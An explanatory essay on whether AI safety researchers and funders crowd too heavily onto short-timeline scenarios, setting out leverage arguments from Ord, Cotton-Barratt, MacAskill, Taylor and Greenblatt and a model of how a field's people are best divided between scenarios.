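# Herding in AI safety: how researchers and funders crowd onto the same high-leverage scenario

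## What does it mean for AI safety to herd onto one scenario?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems more capable than today's. Nobody in the field knows when such systems will arrive or what will go wrong when they do, so people have to choose which possible future to prepare for. Many choose the one where they think their work would matter most. If most of them choose the same future, too many people may prepare for it and too few for the others. This is called herding when it happens because people copy one another, or because they reason alike without accounting for each other's choices.

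### Who works on AI safety and who pays

AI safety covers many kinds of harm. More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of the evidence. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the review sorts the risks into three groups: malicious use, such as cyberattacks; malfunctions, from unreliability to loss of control over AI; and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. The extreme form of loss of control is AI takeover, in which AI systems with aims that nobody intended take power from humanity. Technical researchers try to build systems that pursue the intended aims (alignment), or to measure and contain systems that may not. Others work on governance, meaning laws, treaties and companies' own rules.

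AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ safety teams, and nonprofits do much of the remaining work. One nonprofit, METR, measures what AI systems can do without human help. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR set a goal of producing the first comprehensive, industry-wide assessments of near-term risk from loss of control. Universities also have research groups, often funded by foundations. Ohio State's *Event Recap* reports that three researchers there won $500,000 for AI safety from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Governments run institutes too, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. By a rough count, about 1,100 people worked full time at these kinds of organisations in 2025, excluding the many academics who do similar research under another name.

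AI companies fund their own safety teams, and governments fund their own institutes. Nearly everyone else relies on foundations and wealthy donors. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the training of newcomers rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the total for 2026 at over $1 billion. The next largest funders, according to estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), are the OpenAI Foundation with $250 million expected in 2026, Longview Philanthropy with $200 million, Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation with about $100 million each, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $64 million.

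Many organisations draw on several of these sources. The nonprofit laboratory FAR.AI gathered commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers. Public and private money also mix in the British institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

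### The basic terms

A scenario describes how advanced AI arrives and what goes wrong, in enough detail to plan for. One might begin with AI companies fully automating their own research by the end of 2027, whereas "AI will be dangerous some day" is too vague to count. The research organisation Forethought works with three scenarios, in which full automation of AI research comes by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

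AI timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI transforms the world, and short timelines put that a few years away. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November that an AI good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May survey of a panel of experts, who gave a median year of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, provided that it comes before 2100 at all, and a one-in-four chance of seeing it by 2039. The survey used a broader milestone, a commercial system that outperforms most professionals in every non-physical occupation at a reasonable price, so the gap between the forecasts comes partly from different definitions and partly from real disagreement.

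A single year also hides how unsure most forecasters are. The philosopher Toby Ord's median estimate for the arrival of AI powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were wrong is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. In *Broad timelines* (2026), he argues that nearly everyone should have a similarly wide range and plan for all of it.

Leverage is how much good a given effort would do if a particular scenario came true, regardless of how likely that scenario is. The definition follows Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*. A researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by two percentage points if automation came in 2027, but by only one point if it came in 2035, has more leverage in the earlier case, other things being equal. The later case may still be the better one to aim at if it is much more probable. Leverage also differs from person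 to person, since an experienced engineer can be useful sooner than a first-year student.

Marginal value is the good done by one more person or dollar, given everyone already working on the problem. If forty teams are testing AI models for deception, the marginal value of the forty-first is whatever it finds that the forty would have missed. That is usually less than the first team found, because of diminishing returns, which means each additional person or dollar adds less than the one before. The first testers catch the obvious failures, and later ones spend more and more of their time rediscovering those failures.

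A problem is neglected when it receives little effort relative to its importance. The Astralis Foundation, for example, looks for neglected work and so funds AI safety capacity in Asia, including China. When returns diminish, one more person can usually achieve a lot on a neglected problem. The scenario with the highest leverage may therefore not have the highest marginal value. How much leverage and marginal value differ depends on how many people already work on the scenario and how fast the returns fall.

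### A hundred people and one question

Suppose a hundred people with similar skills, who have never met, want the arrival of advanced AI to go well. Each considers a question from *Timelines to what?*: "in which timelines does your work matter the most?" Each thinks there is a one-in-four chance that AI transforms the world within three years. Each also notices that if this happens, few others will have had time to help, so one more person would make a big difference. All hundred give the same answer, "if AI comes within three years", and plan their careers around it. Some draft emergency plans for AI companies and some test the models now on sale. Nobody begins a doctorate, founds an institute or trains students, because none of that would produce results in time.

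These researchers and funders themselves estimate a three-in-four chance that AI will arrive more slowly, but nobody has prepared for that. Yet a friend checking any one person's reasoning would have found no mistake. Preparing for fast AI may even have been the right choice for the first person to make it, but it was less clearly right for the hundredth, who would have done better to ask what the other ninety-nine were doing.

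How much the hundred lose depends partly on whether the missing work could have waited. Forethought thinks some of it would lose value if delayed. A safety community in China takes years to build, and a candidate for a state legislature needs a decade or so to reach an office with influence over AI. Ord adds new research fields, movements and books to the list of slow work. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a one-in-five chance transformative AI comes first, which still leaves the project 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. One reply to his essay argues that work aimed at an early arrival mostly carries over to a later one, more so than the reverse. If that is right, the hundred's work helps in the slow scenario more than they intended.

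The hundred form a portfolio, meaning a division of people and money among scenarios and kinds of work. Crowding means that one scenario has more people and money than would do the most good overall, whatever the cause. The best available portfolio may be uneven. It might put seventy of the hundred on the three-year scenario, if early arrival is likely enough or the work there is valuable enough.

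### Four ways to end up agreeing

If a hundred people work on the same scenario, the number alone doesn't show how they came to choose it. They might have copied one another. A newcomer who cannot judge the technical evidence might adopt the timelines of a researcher he admires, and the next newcomer might treat their agreement as a further reason to believe those timelines. In the extreme case this becomes an information cascade, in which later people make the same choice as earlier ones and ignore their own evidence. A hundred opinions may then rest on what two or three people saw, and if those few change their minds, the rest may well follow. One person who replied to Ord's essay tries to avoid "deference cascades" by stating probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to anybody, but admits that their independent views are hard to separate from deferred ones because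 they formed them in conversation with many others.

In the story, though, nobody copied anybody. People converged because they shared a goal, a method and most of the facts. Many people in AI safety come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, where they learned to rate problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* applies that scheme to AI timelines by asking which timelines are more likely and in which we can have more impact. People who start from similar estimates will tend to reach the same conclusion even if each works alone. Advice to think for themselves won't spread them out, because they have already done so. They lack a count of who else is working on what.

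Good evidence also makes people agree. In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of Lifland and colleagues had put a 50% chance on the automated researcher arriving before 2029. After the report, all of them expected it in 2027, and they gave the report as the biggest reason. Other forecasters also had reason to expect faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of events and found that superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting world affairs), AI researchers and the general public had all expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies had mostly expected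 slightly faster progress. When nearly everyone has made the same mistake, correcting it will look like herding from the outside.

We should want people who follow the facts to converge in this way. But where many forecasts rely on one report, an error in that report would affect all of them. Evidence about when AI will arrive changes the probability of a scenario, and therefore how many people should prepare for it, but it does not show whether enough people are already preparing. There may be more of them than the work can use, even if their forecast of 2027 is correct.

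Finally, someone may have considered the overall allocation of effort and deliberately concentrated part of it on one scenario, though that choice can still be a mistake. At Coefficient Giving, Claire Zabel launched a team in 2025 to work out what the organisation should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams there divide the work by theme and hedge across timelines. Seen alone, Zabel's team would look like a single large bet on early arrival, but it is one part of a wider plan. Ord draws a similar distinction for the field as a whole. He uses hedging against early arrival to mean giving it somewhat more weight than its probability alone warrants, because the world would be least prepared for it, and betting on early arrival to mean going well beyond that.

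In practice, researchers come to work on a scenario for a mix of reasons. A researcher may read METR's report because a colleague urged her to, reason from it correctly on her own, and then take a job that a funder deliberately created. Only copying and parallel reasoning that ignores other people's choices count as herding, but any of these reasons can lead to crowding.

### Threats, designs and policy routes

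Very short timelines are the main example of a scenario that may draw too many people, but a field can also crowd onto one threat. Besides AI takeover, Forethought lists the risks that a handful of people gain control of most of the world's resources, that machine persuasion damages a society's ability to reason, and that somebody fixes the values of the future too early. A field that worked only on takeover would neglect the others. A field can also crowd onto one design of AI, for instance by studying only large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which Ord points out did not exist nine years before he wrote. It can crowd onto one policy route, such as persuading a particular American administration, or onto one kind of remedy. Another reply to Ord's essay objects that too much effort goes into solving alignment and too little into slowing AI down.

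These choices tend to be linked. In Forethought's 2027 scenario, transformative AI very likely comes from one of the current US front-runners, mainly through better software, in a world with no binding international agreement on it and little use of AI in most industries. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and AI has long been widely used across the economy. Anyone planning for 2027 is therefore also planning for a particular country, a few companies and roughly today's kind of model, often without having considered any of these separately.

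## Does leverage reasoning really favour short timelines?

Someone who thinks early AI has only a one-in-four chance may still have good reason to plan for it. The expected value of work in a scenario is the scenario's probability multiplied by the work's leverage. If work has four times as much leverage in the early scenario, it is worth more there than in the late one, even though the late one is three times as likely. People who recommend focusing on short timelines think the difference in leverage is large, for four main reasons.

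The case for prioritising short timelines usually starts with how few people could contribute. If AI transforms the world in 2028, only people who already work on safety, or who can begin almost at once, will have contributed anything. If it happens in 2045, two more decades of researchers, officials and heads of government will have worked on the problem, so any one person's share will be small. Early AI is also easier to plan for, because we know roughly which companies would build it, by what methods and under which governments. It is probably more dangerous too, since institutions will have had less time to prepare, so there is more harm to prevent. Finally, much of the work on slower scenarios can wait until 2030 has passed without such a transformation, whereas nobody can prepare for a fast scenario after it has happened.

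### How the argument began

Similar reasoning once led to the opposite advice. In 2014 Ord wrote *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, about threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He argued that people are nearsighted about time, so a researcher who spends a decade making one kind of AI safe may learn that it was the wrong kind, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. But an early hour spent recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore recommended spending a decade choosing a direction, acquiring skills and building a movement, and doing more of the direct research afterwards.

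He allowed one exception, for research that has to be done in stages, with each stage depending on the one before. But he was less certain of this than of anything else in the essay. His advice also relied on the forecasts of the time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The decade he had in mind ended in 2024, so even on his original schedule the balance should now be moving towards direct research.

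Ord later added a note to the essay crediting Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with a strong reason to do some direct work early. Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled that reason in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He defined "soon" as AI arriving within 20 years and "later" as AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, so he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The benefit of one more researcher-year is therefore inversely proportional to the total. If the later problem will eventually receive ten times as much work as the sooner one, an extra researcher-year on it achieves a tenth as much.

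The comparison comes down to three ratios:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here S stands for AI coming soon and L for AI coming later. The value of a little extra work is v, the probability of the scenario is p, the relevance of work done today is n, and r is all the work that people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution. The median estimates from researchers at the institute were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, even though almost everyone at the time thought early AI much less likely.

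That model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt built a second model on the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and so effort compounds. Somebody who adds 1% to the work done so far then also adds 1% to the final total, whenever AI arrives, so the later problem's bigger total is no longer a disadvantage. The comparison depends instead on how much work each problem has already received. The researchers' median answer was that the later problem had received three times as much, which makes work on the earlier problem 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as valuable as work on the later one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

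Five people's individual estimates of how much more work the later problem would get ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. In the first model, early work is worth about an eighth as much as later work if we use the lowest answer to every question, and about 150 times as much if we use the highest. Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion.

In 2015 he used "soon" to mean any time up to 2035, so Forethought's 2027 and 2035 scenarios both belong to his early period. He was comparing 2035 with something like 2060, and the gap in total work between 2027 and 2035 is likely to be smaller. If the total grows by 10 to 25% a year, the range Forethought gives for the past growth of effective altruism, it would be about two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Scarcity would still favour the earlier date, but by less than the factor of ten in his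 model.

By 2022 the advice to act as if timelines were short was common enough that someone asked on an online forum whether it was sound. The questioner pointed out that the advice fails if returns to extra work don't diminish. It also weakens if the most useful work comes just before AI arrives, since a newcomer might then do better to train first. Young people may also have a comparative advantage in the slower scenarios. The person who answered recommended the essays by Ord and Cotton-Barratt.

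### What a slow project has to offer

In March 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote the fullest recent defence of short timelines in a long reply to Ord's *Broad timelines*. He agreed with many of Ord's points but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He put the chance of full automation of AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Besides scarcity, predictability and danger, he mentioned the psychological benefit that people think more practically about events that feel close.

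He also argued that work done in case AI arrives early would mostly still be useful if it arrived later, and he expected such work to do little damage in that case. A laboratory that learns to monitor today's models will presumably have staff and methods that remain useful in 2035, while research on the AI of 2035 may be about systems that nobody has designed yet. One reader doubted that the damage would be small. This reader wrote that companies such as Anthropic justify building more powerful AI by saying that it may come soon anyway and that careful people should be at the front. If it would not otherwise have come soon, that reasoning helps to speed it up. The objection applies much more to AI companies than to people who test their models.

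Ord accepts giving early AI some extra weight but objects to planning around one date. Well-informed people disagree about when transformative AI will come, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that nearly all of those who disagree are wrong. Forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is a leading figure among those who expect AI early. Yet when Ord wrote, Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028, the year he considered most likely. His 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord read this forecast as a 28% chance during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that.

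Because his own range is so broad, Ord still considers slow projects. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but changed his mind when he worked out how little the risk of missing the deadline would reduce its value. He concedes that scarcity gives direct work done now an extra advantage that sometimes outweighs the loss from arriving too late. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

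The post *Timelines to what?* offers a way to check how far extra leverage changes such a choice. It considers someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make her 40% more effective until the end of 2036. It focuses on when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, rather than on when AI arrives. Greenblatt roughly estimated that 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% after that. So even Greenblatt, who urges most people to focus on short timelines, expects 85% of what matters to happen after 2028.

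On those figures, the degree is slightly better than going straight to work. The student gives up the 15% that falls before 2029 and gains 18%, which is 40% of the 45% that falls between 2029 and 2036. The author then adds leverage by counting effort as three times as effective in the years before 2029 and a third as effective after 2036. Rescaled to total 100%, the weights for the four periods become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The student now gives up 44% to gain about 17%, so the degree is clearly a mistake.

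The figure of three is weakly supported. It comes from answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, and the author admits it may be totally wrong. But this hardly affects the decision, because the degree is the worse choice whenever the early years have more than 1.2 times the leverage of the next eight.

A 40% improvement is small compared with the gains Ord has in mind. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord reckons that founding it did thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have done. On the leverage-weighted figures, to match the quick alternative, a project that achieved nothing before 2029 would have to do about 1.8 times as much good in every later period, and one that achieved nothing before 2033 about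 three times as much. Ord thinks that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. If he is right, the leverage argument rules out modest investments such as the degree, but many of the best slow projects would still beat the quick alternative.

### Whether danger raises leverage

It seems natural to work where the danger is greatest. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt said that the safety community had paid too much attention to optimistic scenarios, and that desperate ones deserved more because much of the risk lies there. Delaney calls this firefighting. Suppose catastrophe is unlikely overall and happens mainly when AI arrives unusually fast. Then the typical catastrophe might come at the 20th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one gives AI only a 20% chance of arriving. Anybody who mainly wants to prevent catastrophe should prepare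 for AI to arrive around then.

Delaney counters this with an argument that draws the opposite advice from the same belief about danger. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely will expect humanity to survive mainly if AI develops slowly. Effort on the fast scenarios may be wasted because they are close to hopeless, so it should go to the slow ones, where it could still change the outcome.

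Both arguments can be right, for people with different estimates of the risk. Delaney refers to a logistic success curve, an S-shaped curve on which the same effort changes the chance of success most when that chance is near 50%. Suppose a research programme improves the odds of a good outcome by a tenth. If the chance of success was 50%, it rises by 2.4 percentage points. If it was 10% or 90%, it rises by less than one point. Other things being equal, someone who gives fast AI a 50% chance of going well and slow AI a 90% chance should work on the fast case. If they instead gave fast AI 10% and slow AI 50%, they should work on the slow case. Greenblatt's advice therefore holds only if the dangerous scenarios still have a reasonable chance of going well.

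Another of Delaney's reasons for acting on longer timelines is that many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years. He adds that the Trump administration may be unusually unwilling to regulate AI, which would make policy work more promising under a later government. Overall, he finds the case for shorter timelines a bit stronger and suggests aiming at roughly the 30th percentile, though he calls this very simplistic and thinks people in different positions should aim at different dates.

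Two people could follow that rule and still plan for different dates. Greenblatt's figures put the 30th percentile in early 2029, and Ord's put it around 2033. Part of the gap is because Ord is forecasting a later milestone than the automation of AI research. The rest is disagreement about probability, which arguments about leverage can't settle.

### What the future is worth if AI does not take over

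MacAskill and Mia Taylor make a different objection in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They accept that scenarios in which advanced AI arrives early are more neglected and carry a higher risk of takeover, but argue that longer timelines give the safety community more time to recruit, raise money and understand the problem. In their 2027 scenario, the community is rich from investments in AI companies but probably cannot spend most of its money usefully before AI research is automated. They also consider how good the future would be if humanity avoids a takeover, which earlier versions of the argument had left out.

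They divide the good that people can do into two kinds. Takeover impact is the reduction in the probability of takeover, multiplied by the value of the future without takeover. Trajectory impact is the improvement in that future, for example from preventing a coup carried out with AI, multiplied by the probability of avoiding takeover. They measure value on a scale from 0, for a future under AI takeover, to 1, for the best future humanity could achieve. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.002 if the future without takeover is worth 0.2, and 0.003 if it is worth 0.3.

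To estimate that value for each scenario, they assume that almost all of it comes from getting close to the best possible future, and that any one of several failures would prevent this. The value is then the probability of avoiding every failure. Each probability below is conditional on avoiding takeover and the failures listed above it.

| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
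|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can strike bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

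Taylor's reasoning about the first row shows why the middle date does best. She defines extreme concentration as fewer than 20people controlling nearly all the world's resources. If AI comes in 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country, with about a 22% risk of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, with roughly a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it succeeds. The combined risk is about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration. By 2035 the risk of an American coup falls to 10%, because AI probably develops more slowly and institutions are better prepared. But China's chance of a decisive lead rises to 30% by 2035 and 50% by 2045.

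On Taylor's figures, a future without takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one (0.27 versus 0.21). On MacAskill's, it is worth 54% more. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore need to cut it by more than about 1.3 points in 2027 on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's, for the earlier scenario to offer more leverage. If they also thought the 2035 scenario twice as likely, the 2027 cut would need to be more than 2.6 to 3.1 times as large as the 2035 one.

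The 2045 scenario would need a 58% advantage to beat the 2035 scenario on MacAskill's figures, and a 93% advantage on Taylor's. The 93% seems to be an error, because Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 printed in the note. Correcting this lowers the necessary advantage to about 75% and does not change the comparison between 2027 and 2035.

Taylor and MacAskill disagree most about values. Taylor gives a 57% chance that people with good enough values would hold power after an early arrival, and MacAskill gives 16%. He leans towards a strict standard, which perhaps only people already sympathetic to utilitarianism would meet, so his totals are much lower than hers. This disagreement has little effect on the choice between dates, because a standard that lowers all three scenarios by a similar proportion barely changes their ratios. Readers who reject the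 idea of a single best future have more reason to doubt the ranking.

MacAskill and Taylor doubt their own result. They call many of their inputs "illegible guesses", and before they started they had expected a later arrival to mean a better future. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They do stand by the principle that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what happens afterwards.

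Their practical advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should lean towards the early scenario, because they may well be able to reduce the risk there by enough to justify it. Funders should lean towards 2035, because grantmakers would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. With a slower arrival they could expand gradually, and might later spend the money on AI workers, which don't need to be recruited or trained. People trying to improve the future rather than prevent a takeover should look furthest ahead, tentatively to 2045, because humanity is more likely to get through a late transition. Greenblatt called this the counterargument he found most sympathetic. He was not persuaded that such work should make up a large share of the total, or that it has more leverage on long timelines, but said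 he was very unsure about both.

The early scenario needs an advantage of only 29 or 54%, which it easily exceeds if near-term effort really is three times as effective, as *Timelines to what?* supposes. MacAskill and Taylor do not estimate how much more risk anybody could remove in 2027 than in 2035. Their calculation gives the advantage required, but a researcher still has to judge whether her own work would be that much more effective in the early scenario.

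### How the evidence of 2026 changes the sum

During this debate about leverage, several prominent forecasters were shortening their timelines. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt almost doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. He had set AI agents to work on two very large software engineering projects, where they could write their own tests and keep correcting their mistakes. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on them. On a difficult AI research task, however, they made between a few days and a little over a week of progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. Most AI research needs that kind of judgement or expensive experiments, which is one reason he stayed below 30%.

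Kokotajlo's group also shortened its timelines. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. An automated coder arrives when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier again, with somewhat more confidence, and by November Lifland and colleagues expected an automated researcher in 2027.

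In September OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An aim is weaker evidence than a forecast, since companies have reasons to sound ambitious, but OpenAI is one of the few organisations that could achieve it. In November Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI with human feedback, had warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A takeover requires very powerful AI, so anyone who agrees with him must think that such AI arriving within three years is at least as likely as a takeover.

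A change of this size in the probabilities can matter more than the corrections to leverage. When the chance of automation by the end of 2028 goes from 15% to nearly 30%, the odds of an early arrival against a later one become almost two and a half times as high. That outweighs the 29 or 54% advantage MacAskill and Taylor found for 2035. It also simplifies the case for short timelines. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt had to explain why anyone should prepare for something improbable. Someone who now expects an automated researcher next year doesn't need that explanation, but someone who shares the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050 still does, even allowing for the panel's broader milestone.

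Leverage has also changed, and in some respects it has fallen. Coefficient Giving alone nearly tripled its commitments between 2025 and 2026, so preparation for an early arrival is less scarce than it was when Greenblatt and Ord exchanged views in the spring. There is also less time left to prepare. MacAskill and Taylor thought that work against takeover had the most leverage if AI research was automated in 2 to 10 years. When they published in January 2026, the end of 2027 was just under two years away, and by December it was about one. An engineer inside an AI company can still change how a model is tested before the end of 2027, but a student who starts a two-year course this winter will graduate too late to help with a scenario set in that year.

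## Why is the most important scenario not always the best place for one more person?

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 formula shows where an extra researcher-year would do more good, but each person who follows it changes the answer for the next person. We need to ask how a whole field should divide its people to find out when they should stop following the formula.

### The best division of a field

Suppose a field's researchers are divided among several scenarios. Each scenario has a probability, p, and stakes, v, which is the good that would come from completely solving its problems if it happened. If n people work on a scenario, they secure a fraction f(n) of that good. (The letters v and n had other meanings in Cotton-Barratt's formula.) The expected good done by the whole field is the sum of p × v × f(n) over all the scenarios.

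One more person adds p × v × f′(n), where f′(n) is the slope of the returns curve at n. If this is higher in one scenario than in another, the field gains when somebody moves to the scenario where it is higher. When returns diminish, each move narrows the gap, and moving people stops helping once the next person would be worth the same everywhere:

p₁ × v₁ × f′(n₁) = p₂ × v₂ × f′(n₂)

If returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model, the slope is proportional to 1/n. The condition then becomes p₁v₁/n₁ = p₂v₂/n₂, so the field should divide its people in proportion to p × v.

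Suppose advanced AI could arrive early or late, and the early scenario is three times as important, counting both probability and stakes. With weights of 3 and 1, the best division of 400 researchers is 300 and 100. If 380 have instead chosen the early scenario and 20 the late one, one more person adds 3/380, or about 0.0079, to the early scenario and 1/20, or 0.05, to the late one. The next person would therefore do about six times as much good in the late scenario, even though the early one is still three times as important.

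The last column of the table gives the size of a field that would do as much good if it divided its people in the best way.

| People on the early scenario | People on the late scenario | Value of one more, early | Value of one more, late | Equivalent well-divided field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 400 |
| 320 | 80 | 0.0094 | 0.0125 | 397 |
| 350 | 50 | 0.0086 | 0.0200 | 378 |
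| 380 | 20 | 0.0079 | 0.0500 | 319 |

A few too many researchers on the early scenario hardly matters. If 320 people work on it instead of 300, the field loses the equivalent of three researchers, but if 380 do, it loses the equivalent of 81, a fifth of its strength.

Comparing the scenarios by importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the same answer. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* multiplies the three together, measuring tractability by the fraction of a problem that doubling the effort would solve. One person adds 5% to a group of 20 but only 0.26% to a group of 380, which is a nineteenfold difference. Because the early scenario is three times as important, the advantage of joining the smaller group falls to about sixfold.

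But a scenario isn't the better choice just because fewer people work on it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that diminishing returns do not guarantee that extra resources do more good on a neglected problem. With 300 people on the early scenario and 100 on the late one, the next person would still achieve no more on the late scenario than on the early one.

### How fast returns fall

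The sixfold difference depends on returns being logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* explains why such returns may be common in research. In a hypothetical field, ten problems take about one year of work each, ten take ten years each and ten take a hundred, and all are equally valuable on average. Researchers who start with the easiest will solve ten problems in the first 10 years of work, ten more in the next 100 and the last ten in the next 1,000. Each roughly tenfold increase in total effort therefore solves ten more problems.

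If researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once, returns fall a little more slowly. Cotton-Barratt modeled this in a spreadsheet with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Doubling the work from 1,000 units to 2,000 divided the value of further work by 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems, the same doubling divided it by 1.9. He doubted the difference mattered much in practice, because work in a real field usually raises new questions rather than using up a fixed stock of them.

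His argument doesn't cover fields where one discovery is far more valuable than the next best, and he warned that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. Both problems could affect AI safety, because a method that aligned any AI system would probably be worth more than most other results combined, and some scenarios have hardly any researchers yet.

If returns fall more slowly, the split that looked wasteful can be the best one. Suppose the value of the next person is proportional to 1/n^η, where a smaller η means a slower fall and η = 1 gives logarithmic returns. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Coefficient Giving treats returns to grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used η = 0.375 to model donations through GiveWell, which recommends charities. With η = 0.375, doubling a group reduces the value of the next person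 by 23% instead of 50%. The best division is then in proportion to (p × v)^(1/η), so weights of 3 and 1 give a split of almost exactly 380 and 20.

Returns to research probably fall faster than returns to GiveWell's charities. Every district needs its own mosquito nets, but a second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds little.

The evidence on research funding doesn't settle how much faster. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) compared the grants of 12,720 researchers in Québec with their publications. It fitted a curve in which the number of papers is proportional to funding raised to a power between 0.19 and 0.32, depending on the discipline. On that curve, twice the money goes with 14 to 25% more papers. If work on a scenario followed the same pattern, the best number of people for the early scenario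 would be between 318 and 334 of the 400.

However, when Mongeon and colleagues excluded outliers, the powers rose to between 0.40 and 0.92. At 0.92, nearly all 400 should work on the early scenario. For highly cited papers in natural sciences and engineering, the power was 1.22, which would mean increasing returns. Their data also concern money per researcher. A researcher's working hours limit what a bigger grant can buy, but a problem can occupy as many researchers as it has open questions.

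### The average person and the next one

A common mistake is to estimate a newcomer's contribution by dividing what a whole field achieves by the number of people in it. Someone did this in a 2022 forum post about the expected value of a career in AI safety. They assumed that safety researchers together had a 10% chance of averting disaster in the cases where the work could plausibly matter, and divided that by the number of researchers they expected. A commenter replied that this gave the average contribution, but that someone choosing a career needs the marginal one. The commenter thought 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would. The poster agreed and added a correction to the estimate's spreadsheet.

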